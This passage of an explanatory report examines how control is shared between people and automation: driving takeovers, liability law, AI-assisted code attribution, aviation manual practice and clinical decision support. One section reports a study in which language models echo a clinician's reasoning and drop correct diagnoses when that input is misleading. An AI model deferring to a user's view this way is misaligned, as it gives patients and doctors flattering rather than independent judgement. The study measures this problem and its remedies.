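Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The percentages alone don't support that conclusion, since a company can behave badly and still be responsible for the smaller part of a crash. Whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough for punitive damages under Florida law is a separate question for the appeal court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August. Electrek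 reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, though its sponsor can introduce it again.

### The UK rule

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility according to who is driving. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely without anyone monitoring it. A company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, must then take responsibility for how the car drives.

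The Act calls the person in the driver's seat the *user-in-charge*. While the car is driving itself, nobody can prosecute the user-in-charge for how it drives, such as for speeding or running a red light. The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as having insurance. The car can signal the user to take over, but it has to give enough time, and the immunity ends when that time is up.

Compensation is handled separately, under a 2018 law. The insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured pedestrian does not have to prove whether the software or a sensor failed. The 2024 Act also provides for official investigators who look for the causes of incidents but do not assign blame or liability. In effect, the UK has separate procedures for the questions that a jury in Florida had to answer together.

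The rule depends on a clear partition. It gives no immunity to someone who uses lane-keeping assistance or supervises a system like Autopilot, because the law still regards that person as the driver. A driver in McGee's position would therefore remain responsible for the driving, although injured people could also try to sue the manufacturer over a defect. Disputes can also arise over a handover, such as whether the car's request was clear and allowed enough time. The government plans to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested it.

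### Marking AI-written code

Git, the most common system for tracking changes to code, can show who committed each line and when. But if a programmer accepts a copilot's suggestion, Git usually records the line under the programmer's name, as if the programmer had written it.

In the documentation for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contributor's legal right to submit the code. A human has to add it, review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. The original version also called for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version.

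Whoever signs off is responsible within the project, whether a person or an AI made the mistake. The "Assisted-by" line could help find the cause, but developers disagreed about its value. In July 2026 Jeff Layton proposed removing it, arguing that many contributors did not follow the rule, that it advertised AI companies for free, and that nobody had made clear what the information was for. Pinchart (2026) pointed out in a reply on the kernel's mailing list that other kernel rules would still require people to disclose their use of AI tools.

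Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a compromise by Christian Brauner that shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM". Corbet also said that at least one maintainer was deleting these lines before accepting code. A September copy of the rules included the shorter line. The version published in November kept the rules on human responsibility but had no section on the line.

Losing the model's version makes related mistakes harder to find. Suppose one version of a model tends to leave out a particular security check. If developers found this mistake in one contribution, they could use the version to find others that may have it. With only the label "LLM", they would have to search all AI-assisted code, and with no label they would have to search all the code.

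But even the longer label did not show what the AI had done. One developer, in a message that Brauner (2026) answered, joked about labels ranging from a translated description to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing the AI's tasks, such as design, code and tests. Such a list would help an investigator more, for example by showing whether an AI had written the tests for its own code.

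The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* encourages contributors to disclose which parts a tool affected, what prompts they used and how they tested the result. It also requires them to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. These disclosures can show where an error entered, but only if contributors make them honestly. Corbet noted in a message that many contributors did not know the rules.

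Making the submitter fully responsible could also create a moral crumple zone. The rule is easier to justify for code than for driving, because a programmer can take another day to read the code or decide not to submit it. Yet half the users in Wu and colleagues' survey sometimes approved code they did not fully understand. The kernel's rule gives submitters a reason not to do this, but it does not make a long contribution easier to understand.

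### The school strike in Minab

In some cases the public has no log. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, to help it strike targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, from November 2026, describes press reports in which US officials blamed ignored warnings, outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI.

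Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

These accounts could all be true. Outdated intelligence can mislead both people and software, and a person who makes the final decision can still rely too much on a machine's output. To establish the AI's role, investigators would need to know how the school became a target, what the system showed about it, and what people checked before they approved the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.

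## Can one system use both designs?

Utah's acne pilot uses both designs in turn. Doctors approve every prescription at first and later check only a sample. Designers can also combine blended and partitioned control within a single drive, flight or consultation. They usually do this to fix a known weakness of one design, such as the abrupt takeover under traded control or the lack of practice under constant help.

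### Sharing the wheel during a takeover

Drivers who take back control from a self-steering car often steer unsteadily at first. Under traded control, they take over all the steering at once, when they may have only just looked up. The car could instead keep guiding the wheel after the driver starts to steer, adding a period of shared control between automated and manual driving.

Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, compared the two kinds of takeover using the same steering software. Thirty people played Angry Birds in a driving simulator while the car drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h. About every two minutes, a stationary car appeared ahead, and a beep signalled the driver to take over with five or seven seconds left. In one drive, the automation switched off as soon as the driver steered or braked. In the other, it dropped to a weaker level and helped the driver change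 lanes.

With shared control, drivers got out of the stationary car's path earlier, kept a steadier line and swerved less sharply, but they passed closer to it. The guidance always aimed for a four-second lane change. In the five-second cases, drivers took about two seconds to react, which left only three, so they were still changing lanes when they reached the stationary car. Drivers who wanted to move over faster had to push against the motor. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2020), in *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*, therefore call for guidance that adapts to the driver and the situation.

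There were four collisions in 300 takeovers under traded control and one in 300 under shared control. The difference is not evidence for sharing, because in all five cases the driver reacted too late, and the shared guidance began only once the driver reacted. Such guidance can steady the steering during a takeover but can't make a driver look up sooner. In 45 takeovers affected by a logging error, the stationary car appeared two seconds before the beep, and the drivers were watching so little that they did not notice it.

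In another simulator experiment, with 32 drivers, Zhou, Chai and colleagues also found that a shared takeover improved safety overall, especially when the automation disengaged for a reason unrelated to the driving.

Whether guidance helps also depends on who starts the takeover. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, had 16 people search for arrows on a laptop while a simulated car drove itself. In half the trials the car asked them to take over, and in the others they took over by themselves after 280 searches. They had no time limit. For the next 2, 7 or 15 seconds, the car either kept steering strongly towards the middle of the lane or gave little or no help. The table shows how hard drivers worked at the wheel, in newton metres per second:

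| | Car asked the driver to take over | Driver started the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Strong lane keeping | 100 | 146 |
| Weak or no help | 87 | 92 |

Drivers who started the takeover themselves had spent longer getting ready (9.5 seconds on average, compared with 5.0) and then resisted the strong guidance. Drivers who had been asked to take over mostly let it steer. The conflict could be worse in real traffic, where a driver may take over because the car is steering badly. Guidance from the same software would then keep pulling the wrong way.

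*Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority* (Maggi, 2022) concludes from this and later simulator work that strong guidance is most useful in the first five seconds after the car requests a takeover, and advises against it when the driver initiates the takeover. Whether the car or the driver initiated it, drivers needed about ten seconds before they could cope with a lane change. A car travelling at 70 mph covers about 310 metres in that time, so it has to detect well in advance that it is reaching its limits. Guidance also requires the automation to keep working throughout the takeover, so a car whose sensors have just failed can't provide it.

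### Regular periods without the machine

People can also deliberately give up the machine's help for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether this makes them better supervisors. Participants in a flight simulation did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while automation handled the engine gauges. They also had to notice when the automation failed, but they caught few of its failures in the first 40 minutes.

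One group then handled the engine gauges manually for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had monitored poorly did so, and a third group kept the automation throughout. In the 40 minutes of automation that followed, the first two groups caught significantly more failures.

This is evidence about vigilance rather than skill, since 90 minutes is too short for much skill to fade. It also doesn't compare partition with blending, because the automation either handled the gauges or left them to the person. The second group's rule is attractive because it spares people who are already watching well from the manual period. Outside a laboratory, though, a reliable machine fails too rarely to show who is watching well, so an employer would have to stage failures or give everyone the manual period.

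Aviation uses manual periods mainly to preserve skill. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2017 advice to airlines, lets the captain decide when to fly by hand after considering the weather, traffic, time of day, the crew's experience and the condition of the aircraft. The FAA advises against blanket bans, such as a ban on flying by hand at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

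Leaving the choice to captains avoids practice at dangerous moments, but pilots will then practise mostly in easy conditions. Automation may hand back control in difficult conditions, as it did on Air France Flight 447. The FAA partly addresses this problem through required training, which now includes preventing stalls and flying by hand without a reliable airspeed reading.

Another gap is that the FAA counts flights with a flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer to follow the planned path, as manual flying. A pilot who follows it practises controlling the aircraft but not working out where to go. In the Boeing 747 study described in section 6, pilots had more trouble with navigation than with hand control, so this practice may not train the skill pilots most need to practise. The advice is also voluntary, and the FAA later used a questionnaire, *SAFO Survey for Training*,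 to ask airlines what they had done in response.

In medicine, practising without AI may harm patients. In the German breast-screening study, radiologists found about one more cancer per 1,000 women with AI than without it. If the AI caused the whole difference, radiologists who read every tenth examination without it would miss about one more cancer per 10,000 women than if they always used it. Hospitals could avoid this by having radiologists practise on old scans with known results, though people may search less carefully when no patient depends on them.

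### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor can write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer and then revise it, so that the doctor alone makes the first judgement and the final decision is blended. A Duke University team recommends this order for software that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds in brain scans, as one of its members explains in TIME. The software helped expert radiologists find them, but it often flagged harmless blurs as dangerous. A radiologist who has already read the scan can compare a false alarm with their own findings.

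Everett and colleagues' randomised trial, introduced in section 4, tested both orders on written cases. The published version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), shows how they differed:

| | AI first | Clinician first |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 27 | 43 |
| Average overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 s | 688 s |
| AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses | 3% of sampled cases | 48% of sampled cases |

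The differences in overall score and time could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most directly affect a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. This seems to contradict the Duke team's advice. These clinicians probably scored higher because this AI was more accurate than clinicians working alone, so its influence usually helped. A tool that raises many false alarms could have the opposite effect.

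Clinicians who judged first still changed some of their answers after they saw the AI's. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, though some of the gain may have come from thinking about the case again.

In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists diagnosed difficult hormone disorders and then reviewed an AI's suggestions. Individual doctors corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong first diagnoses when the AI's suggestion differed. They also sometimes adopted a wrong suggestion, so judging first does not prevent automation bias.

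The AI's answer can't influence a judgement the doctor makes before seeing it, but a doctor who knows the answer is coming may search less thoroughly. In an experiment mentioned in Section 6, people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

The AI's answer loses its independence more easily. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the clinicians who judged the case first then pasted their answers into the system along with it. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but it often repeated the clinician's diagnoses. A doctor may take this agreement as confirmation even though it partly reflects their own answer.

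*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this echo with 61 published medical cases and eight language models, some of them at several reasoning settings. When the models were given an expert's reasoning, the share of runs in which they listed at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 66% to 94%. When they were given misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, they included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell the most, by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. Newer models may resist misleading input better, but more reasoning reduced the effect only in some model families.

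The simplest remedy is for the software to get the AI's answer before passing on the doctor's view, then show both. If the AI has to see the doctor's view, telling it that the doctor is uncertain also helps. Lopez and colleagues found that this recovered accuracy lost to misleading input in the three models they tested, while keeping the benefit of good input.

Doctors who consult the same AI may also become less independent of each other. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors diagnosed 100 cases before and after seeing an AI's response. Afterwards, they ranked the correct diagnosis higher, and their agreement on the most likely diagnosis rose from 66% to 77%. Some of this agreement is welcome, because doctors who are right agree with each other. But if the AI misleads two doctors in the same way, a patient who gets a second opinion from one won't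 learn of the other's error.

### Help that fades as people improve

A learner usually needs more help at the start than later. Farhadi and colleagues describe therapy robots that adjust their help to a patient's performance and engagement. For example, a robot may guide the arm of someone relearning to reach after a stroke. In the blending formula from section 2, the robot starts with a high α and lowers it as the patient improves, until the patient moves the arm alone.

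As an illustration, suppose the robot sets its share of control after each attempt by this rule:

next α = 0.8 × current α + 0.05 × distance from the target in centimetres

If α is 0.6 and the hand lands on the target, the next α is 0.48. If the hand misses by 2 cm, α falls only to 0.58, and if it misses by 4 cm, α rises to 0.68. After ten accurate attempts in a row, α is down to 0.06.

The factor of 0.8 reduces the help even when nothing goes wrong, so each attempt tests whether the patient can manage with slightly less. Without this factor, α would never fall, and a strong robot could keep the hand on target indefinitely while the patient did little of the work.

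The rule can still leave α stuck. If a patient misses by 2 cm every time, α settles at 0.5. A patient who stops trying will probably miss by more and so get more help. Measuring muscle activity as well as accuracy could help distinguish a patient who can't reach the target from one who isn't trying.

The evidence for fading is indirect. In the guidance experiments in section 6, people who had practised with frequent physical guidance did worse once it was removed. Reducing the guidance during practice should therefore help, but those experiments don't show how fast to reduce it. A direct test would compare how well people move without the robot after practising with either fading or constant help.

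A coding assistant could fade its help in the same way, from complete functions to hints and then to comments on the trainee's own code. The trials in section 7 compared fixed kinds of help, so they don't show whether fading would teach people more. Trainees would probably take longer to finish their work as the help faded.

### More modes to confuse

Some combinations need little attention from the person. A car can help steer all the time and also brake by itself when a collision is imminent. Steering is blended because small errors are common and the driver can correct them by feel, while emergency braking is partitioned because the driver may not have time to react. The driver doesn't have to choose between the two, although a false alarm can still make the car brake.

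Other combinations add modes that the driver has to keep track of. Two modes allow only two switches, from automated to manual driving and back, but three modes allow six and four allow twelve. In van Dintel's shared takeover, touching the wheel or brake put the car into a third, cooperative mode instead of giving the driver full control. The driver had to press a button to switch the guidance off. Until then, someone who thought they were driving manually would still feel the motor pull.

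Gradual handovers can worsen the loss of situation and mode awareness, which De Winter and colleagues list first among six pitfalls of automation. Maggi, Romano and Carsten asked drivers how much authority they felt they had over the steering during each kind of handover. Ratings averaged 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7 and did not differ clearly between the kinds, even though the car steered strongly in some of them.

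Some drivers also struggled when strong lane keeping ended after a takeover that the car had requested. Half of them kept a less steady line, possibly because they thought the car was still in charge. Matching the design to the complexity of the road, as Petermeijer proposes, could cause the same confusion on an ordinary trip from a motorway into a city.

Gradual handovers also make it harder to tell who was in control when something went wrong. *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) found that standards and research papers disagree on when a transfer of control ends. In one common account, the automation switches off when the driver first steers or brakes. A 2016 SAE document defines the end of the transfer in one passage as when the driver touches the wheel or pedals, and in another as when the driver has regained stable control.

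Suppose a driver grips the wheel 1.5 seconds after a warning, starts to steer at 2 seconds and hits a barrier at 4 seconds, and that drivers typically need 10 seconds to steer stably again. The transfer ended at 1.5 seconds if gripping the wheel completes it, and at 2 seconds if starting to steer does. If it requires stable steering, it was still under way when the car crashed. If the car was also guiding the wheel, the driver and the car were both steering, whichever definition we use. A law can still fix the moment when responsibility passes to the driver, as the UK's does when the time for a takeover runs out, but the driver could then be responsible while the car is still guiding the wheel.

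Adaptive rules add a further difficulty, because the weight each party had may depend on a wrong measurement. Suppose a car strengthens its guidance when a camera detects that the driver is drowsy. The camera wrongly registers a squint in low sun as drowsiness, and the driver can't overcome the stronger motor in time to avoid a cyclist. A record of the forces on the wheel would show only that the motor pushed hard. To find the cause, an investigator would also need the camera's reading and the rule that turned it into a stronger push. If the rule had adapted to this driver over months of use, the investigator would need the version running that day.
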